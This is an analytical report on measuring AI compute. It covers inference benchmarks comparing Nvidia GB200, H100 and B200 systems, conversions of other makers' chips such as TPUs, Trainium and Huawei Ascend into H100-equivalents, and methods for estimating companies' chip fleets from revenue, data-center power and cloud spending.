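The runs Epoch AI used come from InferenceX, an open benchmark that SemiAnalysis launched in 2025 as InferenceMAX. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, the benchmark runs models on real hardware with fixed lengths of text or with AgentX's recorded coding sessions, and repeats a test when the software or another part of the setup changes. Each result links to a public log with the exact commands, so anyone with the same hardware can repeat the test.

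The main measures are throughput, in tokens per second per chip, and interactivity, which is how fast each user's answer appears. The table shows SemiAnalysis' results for DeepSeek-R1 with about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Both systems used FP8, and throughput includes input tokens.

| Tokens per second for each user | GB200, tokens per second per GPU | H100, tokens per second per GPU | Ratio per GPU | Ratio per megawatt | Ratio per dollar |
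|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 6,310 | 554 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 7.2 |
| 77 | 5,707 | 224 | 25.5 | 18.7 | 16.0 |
| 100 | 4,728 | 149 | 31.7 | 23.2 | 20.0 |

SemiAnalysis doesn't name the software used on either system, so the ratios may partly reflect better software on the newer one. It also warns that some systems run prefill and decode on separate GPUs, and that it calculates cost and power for these systems per prefill or decode GPU rather than across all their GPUs. This makes the last two columns less certain than the ratio per GPU.

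The ratio rises with response speed because the H100's throughput falls much sooner. Between 54 and 100 tokens per second, the GB200 loses a quarter of its throughput and the H100 loses almost three quarters. An operator has to serve fewer users at once to give each one faster answers, so each weight fetched from memory is used for fewer requests. The number of simultaneous requests falls from about 1,554 to 333 on the GB200 system and from 95 to 16 on the H100 system.

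The H100 is also at a disadvantage when a model is too large for one server, as in Nvidia's 30x comparison. DeepSeek-R1 takes up 671 gigabytes in FP8, but an eight-GPU H100 server has only 640 gigabytes of memory, so the operator has to split a single copy between two servers. A GB200 rack can hold several copies.

One system's speed can also vary widely with the number of simultaneous requests. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites two MLCommons results for Rubin racks. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second in total, or 32 per user. With five, it produced 804 in total, or 161 per user. A vendor could truthfully publish either total, though they differ by a factor of 61.

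Benchmarks therefore plot a curve of throughput against response speed. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) explains that each point is a different configuration of the system, tuned for a different balance between the two. A ratio between two chips is valid only at the response speed at which it was measured.

### How much the links contribute

A second InferenceX comparison, SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, comes closer to isolating the effect of the links between GPUs, because the GPUs in its two systems differ by only 11% in peak speed. The GB200 rack connects 72 GPUs over NVLink. Each B200 server connects eight, and the servers connect to each other over Ethernet, which has one eighteenth of NVLink's bandwidth per GPU. Both systems ran DeepSeek R1 in FP4 with Nvidia's Dynamo and TensorRT-LLM software and used multi-token prediction, in which the model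 drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them together. Prompts and answers were each about 1,000 tokens long.

| Tokens per second for each user | GB200's throughput relative to B200, per GPU |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1.15 |
| 75 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 2.23 |
| 125 | 4.39 |
| 150 | 3.30 |
| 200 | 1.30 |
| 250 | 0.97 |

During each decode step, the GPUs exchange data about 120 times, because each of roughly 60 layers sends tokens to their experts and then collects the results. Over NVLink, the GPUs can do arithmetic while most of this data is in transit, but over Ethernet the transfers outlast the arithmetic and the GPUs have to wait. The GB200's advantage over the B200 is largest at medium speeds, where its best configuration spreads the experts over 32 GPUs and the B200's spreads them over eight. At the highest speeds, both systems spread the experts over eight GPUs, and the advantage disappears.

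The exact peak of 4.39 is uncertain. SemiAnalysis lists GB200 runs at 91 and 164 tokens per second but none in between, so the value at 125 must be an interpolation. The ratio's rise and fall is much better supported because it appears across many runs.

Software can move these curves within weeks. According to a summary on SemiWiki, the GB200 gained 20% or more on InferenceX in about a month as Nvidia's code for spreading experts across GPUs improved.

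### Generation inside a training run

In reinforcement learning, training includes inference, which developers run on some or all of the same chips. The model writes many answers to each problem before each update to its weights. Writing these answers is subject to the limits of decode, while learning from their scores is compute-bound, like pretraining.

If a model is trained once on every token it generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic (two of every eight operations per active parameter). It takes a larger share of the time because the chips run further below their peak during generation than during training.

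The share of reinforcement learning time spent on generation can be roughly estimated from measurements of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which have the same architecture. Nvidia trained V3 on GB300s at 1,648 teraFLOP/s per GPU, or about 7,000 tokens per second. In SemiAnalysis' FP4 runs of R1 on the GB200, half of the tokens processed were output. Counting only those, each GPU generated about 7,300 tokens per second when each user received 18 per second, and 3,850 when each user received 91. At these rates, generation would take one to two times as long as training on the same tokens, or half to two thirds of the total reinforcement learning time.

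How much this adds to a whole training run depends on how much reinforcement learning the run includes. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used a fifth as much compute as pretraining. The share is probably higher in current models, because compute for reasoning training was growing very fast when R1-Zero was released in early 2025. The table applies the timing estimate to R1-Zero's share and to an assumed case where reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining.

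| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Generation's share of all operations | Generation's share of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 4% | 12–21% |
| Equal | 12.5% | 30–46% |

These shares are for well-tuned systems and short answers. Long answers are harder to generate efficiently. At 18 tokens per second, a 30,000-token answer takes 28 minutes, and if the developer waits for the slowest answers before updating the model, many chips may be mostly idle near the end. Faster generation shortens the wait but lowers throughput. But no user is waiting during training, so developers can usually choose slower speeds than a chatbot company would, and the GB200's lead over the H100 is smaller at those speeds.

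Even a very large gain in generation has a limited effect on the whole run. Suppose a run on H100s spends half its time generating, and the GB200 is 11 times as fast at that and 2.2 times as fast at the rest, as in MLPerf. Per GPU, the whole run would speed up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.5/2.2 + 0.5/11} \approx 3.7$$

If generation takes only a fifth of the time on H100s, the factor is 2.6, close to the GB200's value of 2.5 H100-equivalents. In the first case, raising the generation ratio from 11 to 25 increases the factor only to 4.0, because most of the remaining time is spent on the part that sped up least. The standard conversion understates the GB200 for runs with a lot of reinforcement learning, but by much less than one would expect from the inference ratios.

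### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI introduced a separate measure for inference, Li's Inference Performance Index, in November 2026. It estimates, in GB300-equivalents, how much of a fixed workload typical of AI agents each chip could handle, given its memory and links as well as its arithmetic speed. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index rates a GB300 at roughly 25 H100s, although the GB300's 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times the H100's. It also gives a GB300 in a 72-GPU rack about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-GPU server.

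The index's ratios are modeled, but InferenceX test results provide a rough check. At about 77 tokens per second per user, the GB200 reached 25 times the H100's throughput. Between 90 and 100 tokens per second per user, it passed 1.9 times the B200's. The index's ratios are therefore plausible for fairly fast responses but would be too high for an operator who accepts slower ones. The comparison is also inexact because the InferenceX tests used DeepSeek-R1 and older Blackwell chips and did not run the index's workload.

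In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) combined the index with chip sales and found that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Per unit of 8-bit speed, a GB300 counts for ten times as much as an H100 in the index, so the total rises faster than 8-bit computing power as Blackwell racks join a fleet of older chips.

A simplified fleet with only these two chips shows how the two growth rates fit together. If GB300s supply 38% of its computing power at the start and all of its growth, a 2.6-fold rise in computing power raises inference capacity by

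$$\frac{0.62 + 10 \times (0.38 + 1.6)}{0.62 + 10 \times 0.38} \approx 4.6$$

If the same fleet then grew another 2.6-fold by adding GB300s, its inference capacity would grow only 3.0-fold, because most of the fleet would already be Blackwell. So the gap between the two growth rates could narrow within a year or two, unless Rubin widens it again.

Epoch AI got a different result in May 2026, when it modeled the world's capacity to serve a model like Kimi K2.6 as growing 3.4-fold a year, the same rate as arithmetic capacity, with little difference between short and long prompts. That earlier analysis assumed only GB200 and GB300 racks at the start and didn't treat the links between GPUs separately. These choices may explain much of the difference, and they show how much estimates of inference capacity depend on how it is modeled.

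### One unit or several

H100-equivalents and Epoch AI's index can rank two companies in opposite orders. Suppose one company has 100,000 H100s and another has 10,000 GB300s in racks. The first has four times as much 8-bit computing power, or 100,000 H100-equivalents compared with about 25,000. But by Epoch AI's index, the second has 2.5 times as much capacity to run agents.

Several research groups conclude that no single number can describe AI hardware. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that how much arithmetic agents need, relative to memory bandwidth and capacity, varies widely with the task and the model. A team from the University of Edinburgh and Imperial College London has built a benchmark, TEAS, that maps which hardware suits which work. The researchers say in EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) that "the cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same." The benchmark also measures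 how long a system waits for agents' tools, which run on ordinary processors.

But adding memory bandwidth as a second standard number would not be enough. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that statistics on the memory stacks beside GPUs leave out designs such as Groq's, which keep their data in memory on the chip. Groq's chip would count as zero bandwidth, even though it can move 150 terabytes per second, almost 19 times as much as a B200.

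Inference capacity also depends on equipment that an index based only on chips leaves out. In a test that Nexithon Technologies describes, the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius added a shared store for earlier context to an eight-GPU B300 server. The server then produced 3.7 times as many output tokens per GPU-hour on coding sessions, because it no longer had to recompute much of the context it had already processed.

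Analysts can calculate H100-equivalents from only a datasheet and a number format. An inference index also requires assumptions about the model, the length of the text and the response speed, which analysts will have to revise as products change. The simplicity of H100-equivalents is a good reason to keep using them to estimate training capacity, but it does not justify using them to estimate how many customers a company could serve. For a training run with a lot of reinforcement learning, an analyst can estimate generation and learning separately, but needs to know how the developer divided the time between them.

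## Comparing Nvidia chips with those of other makers

AMD's MI355X has the same rated speed as a GPU in a GB200 rack, and Google's TPU v7 is rated only slightly slower. The table uses dense 8-bit speed, in teraFLOP/s, to convert other makers' chips into H100-equivalents. Google, Amazon and AMD publish ratings for their chips, but the figures for Huawei's chips vary by source and version, so the table gives ranges for them.

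| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed (format) | H100e | Memory, GB | Largest scale-up domain, chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 (FP8) | 1 | 80 | 8 |
| Google TPU v5p | 459 | 918 (INT8) | 0.46 | 95 | 8,960 |
| Google TPU v6e | 918 | 1,836 (INT8) | 0.93 | 32 | 256 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2,307 | 4,614 (FP8) | 2.33 | 192 | 9,216 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 | 1,299 (FP8) | 0.66 | 96 | 64 |
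| Amazon Trainium3 | 671 | 2,517 (FP8) | 1.27 | 144 | 144 |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | 2,615 (FP8) | 1.32 | 192 | 8 |
| AMD MI355X | 2,517 | 5,033 (FP8) | 2.54 | 288 | 8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 280–400 | 560–800 (INT8) | 0.28–0.40 | 64 | 8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780–800 | 1,500–1,600 (INT8, assumed) | 0.76–0.81 | 128 | 384 |

Trainium3 is counted as almost two Trainium2s only because Amazon sped up 8-bit arithmetic. In BF16 the two chips have the same peak speed, about 0.68 times that of an H100, though Trainium3 gives developers who train in BF16 more memory.

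The Ascend ranges come from Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data. Most sources put the 910B at 320 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, but its fastest version is over 40% faster than its slowest. The 910C is essentially two 910Bs in one package, according to xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910*. People usually quote 800 teraFLOP/s for the 910C, which is twice the speed of the fastest 910B. Official figures may also overstate the chips' performance, since CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that the 910B improved on the original 910 by less than Huawei advertised.

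Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT counts as about half an H100, less than the 910C. Epoch AI notes that Huawei shrank the chip's two pieces of silicon for arithmetic from about 665 square millimeters each to about 400, probably so that fewer chips made in a Chinese factory would have defects.

### Memory

The TPU v6e has 93% of an H100's peak speed but 40% of its memory. A developer has to split a large model across more TPUs, which then spend more time exchanging data.

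Huawei sells two versions of the Ascend 950 that have the same arithmetic circuits and therefore count as the same number of H100-equivalents. The 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes per second from memory, and the 950DT reads 4. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, where memory bandwidth matters less.

Including price can change the comparison again. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much FP4 speed per dollar, but the two chips tie on memory bandwidth per dollar.

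ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts in H100-equivalents, but warns that the unit misleads for Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia slowed down to meet US export rules for China. The H20 has 15% of an H100's 8-bit speed and less than half of a 910B's. It is still good at running models because Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed far more than its memory.

### The size of the scale-up domain

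Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, with copper cables inside each shelf of eight chips and optical links between shelves. Lockwood's *Ascend 910* lists the system's speed as up to 300 petaFLOP/s and its price as $8.2 million. The speed must be for BF16, because Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Ascend AI chip ecosystem scales* lists one 910C at 780 teraFLOP/s in that format, and 384 of them come to about 300 petaFLOP/s.

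A GB200 rack has 72 Nvidia GPUs and reaches 180 petaFLOP/s in BF16. Huawei's CloudMatrix is 1.7 times as fast on paper, with 5.3 times as many chips. It costs about $27,000 per petaFLOP/s, compared with about $17,000 for a GB200 rack priced at $3.1 million. But a model too large for one GB200 rack could run entirely on the CloudMatrix's fast links. H100-equivalents don't reflect this advantage, because 384 Ascend chips count the same in one CloudMatrix as in 48 separate servers.

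A pod of 9,216 Google TPUs is far larger than Nvidia's NVL72 rack, but its chips are connected differently. In the Nvidia rack, switches connect every GPU to every other at full speed. A TPU has direct links only to its neighbors, so data for a distant chip must pass through the chips in between. The TPU design works well for training jobs in which each chip mostly exchanges data with its neighbors, and less well when any chip may need to send tokens to any other, as in a mixture-of-experts model.

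Ding and colleagues used recorded runs to estimate how much faster links would help Google's TPU v6e and Nvidia's A100. On small and medium jobs, the training speedup from doubling the link speed was up to 100 times as large on the TPUs as on the GPUs, mostly because the GPUs gained almost nothing. The TPUs had more to gain because the v6e's links carry 100 gigabytes per second in each direction, while the A100's carry 300. Large jobs on GPUs benefited more from a larger scale-up domain.

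### How much of the peak other chips reach

SemiAnalysis tested large BF16 matrix multiplications in December 2024. The H100 reached about 720 teraFLOP/s, or 73% of its peak, and AMD's MI300X reached about 620, or 47%. The MI300X therefore delivered 0.86 times the H100's throughput, although its specified peak is 1.32 times as high. AMD has improved its software since then, so the gap may well be smaller now.

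He et al. trained the same 1-billion-parameter model on two Nvidia H100s and on two Huawei Ascend 910s. With each maker's standard software, MFU was 48.5% on the H100s and 40.2% on the Ascends. Training programs that AI agents wrote for each chip raised MFU to 50.8% on the H100s and 46.4% on the Ascends. The gap shrank by almost half, so immature software seems to explain much of Huawei's disadvantage in this test. But the job was tiny, and with 32 Ascends the standard software reached only 33.6%.

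The first pair of figures would lower an Ascend's value in H100s by 17% and the second by 9%, so a 910C would equal about 0.66 or 0.73 of an H100 instead of 0.8. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a lower figure of 0.6 from researchers at DeepSeek.

An Ascend chip's MFU is also hard to convert back into a speed. For a 910B, an MFU of 40.2% could correspond to anything from 113 to 161 teraFLOP/s, depending on the version.

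Google trained PaLM on 6,144 TPU v4 chips in 2022 with a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 46%, higher than the 41% Meta reached for Llama 3 405B on H100s. The comparison is reasonable because both models are dense and very large, though a different company tuned each training run. Independent figures for Amazon's Trainium are harder to find, perhaps because Anthropic is the only large outside customer for Trainium2.

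Software also affects which chips developers choose. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends testing each chip with its maker's own training software, and warns that a model designed for one chip may not run well on another without changes. Google has an interest in giving that advice, since many models were first written for Nvidia's chips, but the MI300X and Ascend results support it.

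### Why errors cancel within one maker's chips

If an analyst assumes that every fleet trains at 40% of its peak, and two companies with H100s and H200s both reach only 30%, the analyst overestimates both by a third, but the ratio between them is still right. The two companies are likely to reach similar percentages because the chips run the same software, have the same arithmetic circuits and slow down under load in much the same way.

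An analyst who assumes the same utilization for chips from different makers can overestimate the compute of one fleet and underestimate that of the other. If an Nvidia fleet reaches 45% of its peak throughput and a Trainium fleet reaches 30%, the estimated ratio of their compute is off by a factor of 1.5.

The same thing happens when analysts estimate chip numbers from a data center's power supply. Besides its AI chips, a server powers processors, memory and networking. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI calculates the server's share of this overhead from datasheets, according to its *Methodology* for data centers. For other makers' chips, it multiplies the rated power by 1.74, a figure taken from Nvidia's GB200 rack. If Google's servers have less overhead than that, Epoch undercounts the TPUs in every Google data center, and its Nvidia counts have no matching error to offset this.

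Comparing the peak speeds of two chips from the same maker cancels only some of the errors. Nvidia's Rubin has 3.5 times the GB300's 8-bit peak but trained at most twice as fast in MLPerf, because Nvidia changed the balance between arithmetic, memory and number formats. The ratio of peak speeds is most reliable for neighboring chips with a similar design.

### Huawei's Horinger and Colossus 2

A November 2026 report by Ben Cottier, summarized in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compares a large Huawei data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Horinger has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, but the capacity figures for the two sites are based on very different evidence.

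For Colossus 2, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) relies mainly on chip counts in the filing that SpaceX made before selling shares to the public. The filing lists 110,000 GB200 processors, 110,000 GB300s and an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s. All of them have the same 8-bit speed:

$$440{,}000 \times \frac{5{,}000}{1{,}979} \approx 1{,}112{,}000\ \text{H100e}$$

The filing's power figures rule out reading "GB200 processor" as a superchip with two GPUs, which would double the total for those chips. The filing gives 210 megawatts for the first 110,000 processors, or about 1,900 watts each, and two GPUs alone would need up to 2,400 watts.

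The filing described the last 220,000 chips, half of the total, as the next phase of expansion. Epoch infers that SpaceXAI finished this phase by June 2026, because the site's cooling equipment and gas turbines could support that many chips.

Huawei has published no such count for the buildings now running at Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates 81,000 H100e from several kinds of evidence:

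- Satellite images show which buildings have finished cooling equipment and which fans are turning. Epoch uses them to estimate power and opening dates.
- The likely chips are 910Bs and 910Cs, based on what Huawei was making at the time.
- The 8-bit speed of the 910C is an assumption.
- Reports say that 76% of the racks in the Horinger New Area are in use. Epoch applies this figure to Huawei's buildings, although it describes the whole district.

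Horinger has 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment and Colossus 2 has 946, so the 7% splits into two parts:

$$7.3\% \approx 18\%\ \text{(power)} \times 41\%\ \text{(H100e per megawatt)}$$

Huawei's site is smaller, and its chips do less arithmetic per megawatt. Epoch's cost estimates, $6.4 billion and $35.8 billion, also give a ratio of 18%, but they are not a separate check because Epoch multiplies every site's power by the same cost per watt, whichever chips it uses.

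The table shows how the result changes with one input at a time.

| Change | Horinger as a share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|
| None | 7.3% |
| Horinger's power is 1.4 times lower or higher than estimated | 5.2% or 10.2% |
| Huawei's racks are all in use | 9.6% |
| All the chips are 910Cs, and they are no faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit | 3.6% |
| SpaceXAI had not finished its latest expansion | 14.6% |
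| The date is July 2026, before Huawei's third building opened | 3.7% |

Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be correct to within a factor of 1.4. The date matters as much as any technical assumption, because each site doubled its capacity in one step during the summer.

Horinger's share would be lower if it were calculated from measured training speeds. If the Ascends deliver three quarters of the performance their specifications suggest, as DeepSeek's figure for the 910C implies, Horinger is equivalent to about 61,000 H100s. In MLPerf, with FP4 and newer software, the GB200 trained about 3.1 times as fast as Hopper chips and the GB300 about 4 times as fast. At those speeds, Colossus 2 is equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, and Horinger's share falls to just under 4%. Nvidia tuned those benchmark runs heavily, so this share is probably near the low end of the range.

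Horinger's share is higher when measured by memory bandwidth. If all its chips are 910Cs, the site has about 9% of Colossus 2's bandwidth, and bandwidth may be a better guide to how many users it could serve. None of these changes would make Horinger even a sixth of the size of Colossus 2. But the range of estimates is wide, so a claim that depended on the share being 7% rather than 4% or 10% would be weak.

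Which data center is largest depends on the unit of measurement. Colossus 2 is the largest by computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which uses Trainium2 chips, first by power capacity, at 1,037 megawatts.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

In August 2026, OpenAI presented test results for Jalapeño, its first chip, developed with Broadcom. OpenAI ran three open models, GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, on SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* reports that Jalapeño delivered 1.5 to 1.9 times as much throughput per kilowatt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks, with 1.7 to 3.6 times lower latency.

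The headline ratio compares throughput per kilowatt of rated chip power. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts and the GB300 at 1,400, so Jalapeño would have only 75% to 95% of the GB300's throughput per chip if the whole range applies to that comparison. The per-kilowatt ratio would matter to a buyer who is short of electricity, while the per-chip ratio would matter to one concerned with the number of chips.

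OpenAI also compared the chips by their share of the data center's total power, which is 1.18 kilowatts for Jalapeño and 2.55 for the GB300. Tom's Hardware says this narrowed the gap, which is odd because by this measure the GB300 uses 2.2 times as much power as Jalapeño, rather than twice as much. These figures are from an appendix and may come from tests with different settings.

Software also affects the comparison. When the GB300 used multi-token prediction, Jalapeño's largest lead in efficiency shrank to about 1.5 times. OpenAI's largest figures, 8.6 to 104.3 times the throughput per kilowatt, apply only at the fastest response speeds the GB300 had previously reached. These multiples are probably so large because the GB300 has little throughput left at such speeds, as with Nvidia's 30x figure for Rubin.

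Jalapeño isn't used to train models, so none of these ratios can be used to convert training compute between chips. OpenAI also left Nvidia's Vera Rubin out of the comparison, although it had agreed to deploy a gigawatt of Rubin systems in the second half of 2026.

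## Estimating a company's compute from outside

AI companies rarely publish how many chips they have. Outsiders estimate the number from chip makers' revenue, from the size and power supply of data centers, or from what the companies themselves say and spend. Epoch AI uses all of these methods, depending on what evidence is available for each company.

### Dividing revenue by price

Nvidia doesn't regularly publish unit sales for each chip, but it reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI converts that revenue into chips in five steps:

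1. Take the revenue of Nvidia's data center division and keep the part that Nvidia calls "Compute", which leaves out networking. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Compute brought in $102.3 billion of the division's $115.3 billion.
2. Subtract 1–5% for software and cloud services.
3. Divide the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors. For example, it said that Blackwell made up nearly 70% of Compute revenue in the quarter ending in April 2025.
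4. Divide each model's revenue by its estimated average price. For an H100 or H200 in 2024, for example, Epoch's range is $25,000 to $32,000.
5. Convert Nvidia's fiscal quarters into calendar quarters, assuming steady sales within each one.

Blackwell's first large quarter shows how to estimate chip sales from revenue. Nvidia had $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the three months to late January 2025. At about $37,000 per GPU, the middle of Epoch AI's price range for a GB200 GPU, that is about 300,000 GPUs. Roughly two thirds of the period fell in 2024, so about 200,000 of them count toward that year. Epoch AI lists 201,198 for the last quarter of 2024.

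Price is probably the weakest input, partly because Nvidia sells some GPUs on their own and others inside complete servers. Estimates for a GB200 rack range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU, and part of that price counts as networking revenue.

### The check against Huang's figures

Jensen Huang's shipment figures through October 2025 are a rare chance to test the model. The table counts his 6 million Blackwell dies as 3 million GPUs, at two dies per GPU.

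| | Epoch's model | Huang | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell GPUs | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both, in H100-equivalents | 10.7 million | 11.6 million | −7% |

Epoch may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, which would make its Hopper count too high and its Blackwell count too low. The Blackwell prices it used may also be too high, especially if many buyers chose the cheaper standalone B200s.

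Epoch's estimate of Hopper units is close to Huang's 4 million partly because its revenue and price figures are both higher than his, and the two differences mostly cancel. Huang said the GPUs brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, while Epoch's model has about $126 billion of Hopper revenue and an average price close to $30,000. Epoch also raised its price ranges for 2024 and 2025 partly because of Huang's disclosure, so the check isn't fully independent. Epoch mentions no such adjustment for Blackwell, so the 15% gap there is a better guide to the method's accuracy.

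### Google's and Amazon's chips

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, so analysts can use Broadcom's accounts in place of sales figures. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year. Custom processors made up roughly 65% of that, and Epoch AI attributes around $12 billion to Google.

Nobody publishes TPU prices, so Epoch estimates what each version costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. This method gives a price of about $12,000 for a TPU v7. One research firm put it at $8,000, which would mean Google got 50% more chips for the same money. Epoch also has to guess, largely from conversations with experts, how many of each version Google bought.

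Amazon's Trainium leaves even less evidence, because Amazon designs the chip itself and doesn't break out Trainium revenue by quarter. Epoch AI based its first estimate, in January 2026, on two data centers that it thought held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. It guessed in its *AI Chip Sales Documentation* that this was about half of all Trainium2s, which led to an estimate of 2.5 million. A month later, Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed", so the estimate had been too high by a factor of 1.8.

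Most of the error came from the guess about the two sites' share of Amazon's chips. Epoch now thinks the sites had about a million chips at the end of 2025, which would be nearly three quarters of Amazon's total. Amazon's disclosure makes the Trainium2 count fairly certain, but estimates for its older chips in 2024 still range from 200,000 to a million. As of February 2026, Epoch left out the newer Trainium3 because it had so little information about it.

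For Huawei, Epoch relies on other analysts, whose estimates also differ. SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department put the figure at 200,000, perhaps because it counted only chips made entirely in China.

### Converting a gigawatt into chips

Large data centers are hard to hide. Permits can show generators and grid connections, and satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment. Analysts use these records and images to estimate a site's power, then how many chips that power could run.

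The simplest conversion assumes that a site draws twice its chips' rated power. One gigawatt would then run

$$\frac{10^9}{2 \times 700} \approx 714{,}000\ \text{H100s} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{10^9}{2 \times 1{,}200} \approx 417{,}000\ \text{GB200 GPUs}$$

The GB200 GPUs count as 1.05 million H100e, so the newer site has almost 50% more computing power from the same electricity.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives more detailed figures for the overhead. The table adds an assumed 20% for cooling and electrical losses. Epoch's range for this last step is 10% to 70%.

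| Per GPU, in watts | H100 site | GB200 site |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power of the chip | 700 | 1,200 |
| Share of the whole server's power | 1,275 | 1,833 |
| With other computing equipment (IT power) | 1,453 | 2,090 |
| With cooling and losses (facility power) | 1,744 | 2,508 |
| **H100e per gigawatt of facility power** | **573,000** | **1,007,000** |

Doubling the chip's power gives about the right total for the GB200 but too low a total for the H100, whose servers need more power relative to the chip.

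Companies often don't say whether "one gigawatt" means facility power or IT power. If it means IT power, the totals rise by 20%, to 688,000 and 1.21 million H100e. An analyst who knew neither the type of chip nor which kind of power was meant could justify any estimate from about 400,000 to 1.2 million H100e.

SpaceX has disclosed enough to test the conversion between GPU counts and power. Around the end of March 2026, its two Colossus sites had about 200,000 Hopper and 250,000 Blackwell GPUs. By Epoch's figures, these need 830 megawatts of IT power, or 990 megawatts of facility power after adding 20% for cooling and losses. SpaceX reported 1.0 gigawatt, which is close to the facility figure.

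Most sites have no such chip count, and satellite images don't show which chips are inside or who is using them. Epoch generally expects 80% of its data center estimates to be within a factor of 1.5 of the true value.

### Statements and spending

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its total capacity over several years: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks these figures most likely refer to IT power. At the end of 2025, that capacity would equal 1.3 million H100 equivalents if all the chips were H100s, or 2.3 million if they were all GB200s. Epoch estimates 1.74 million, assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had been selling a few months earlier.

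Spending gives a second estimate. An analyst divides the yearly rate of spending on rented chips by the price of running one H100-equivalent for a year, which has 8,760 hours. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Epoch infers a rate of about $3.6 billion a year at the end of 2024 and assumes a price of $1.95 an hour:

$$\frac{\$3.58\times10^{9}}{\$1.95 \times 8{,}760} \approx 209{,}000\ \text{H100e}$$

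For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the spending-based method gives 1.64 million H100e, 6% below the power-based estimate. The two estimates were further apart at the end of 2024, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

Anthropic's figures for 2025 are harder to reconcile. Epoch's main source is a memo to investors from OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in how its rival compares. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on computing that year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it uses many Trainiums and TPUs, which are cheaper than Nvidia's chips.

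Spending has become a worse guide to compute in 2026 because prices now vary so much. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October. If they are Blackwells, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, roughly three times that of long contracts in August 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. That would rent 3 million H100e at $1.50 an hour but only 1 million at $4.50. Anthropic probably had more than 1 million in December 2025, so the lower estimate is probably wrong, but outsiders don't know the average price it pays.

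### Sold, installed, owned and used

A chip that Nvidia has sold may not be running yet. Nvidia counts revenue when it delivers the hardware, and the recipient may be a server maker rather than a data center. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months. Later that year, it said installation took weeks. Many buyers of early GB200 racks waited months longer because the racks overheated.

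The company that owns a chip may rent it to someone else. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. SpaceX owns Colossus 1, but Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of it. Anyone who adds the chips SpaceX owns to the chips Anthropic uses would count that site twice.

Google shows how much the stages can differ. By Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025:

- Google owned 4.98 million H100e, three quarters of it in TPUs.
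- About 69% of this was up and running, or 3.42 million.
- Google DeepMind, its AI lab, used about 46% of the running chips, or 1.58 million. Google Cloud's customers and Google's other products used the rest.

The 46% figure for DeepMind's share involves a lot of guesswork, and Epoch's range is 32% to 67%. Google has said that about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to Google Cloud, but that half includes business customers' use of DeepMind's own models.

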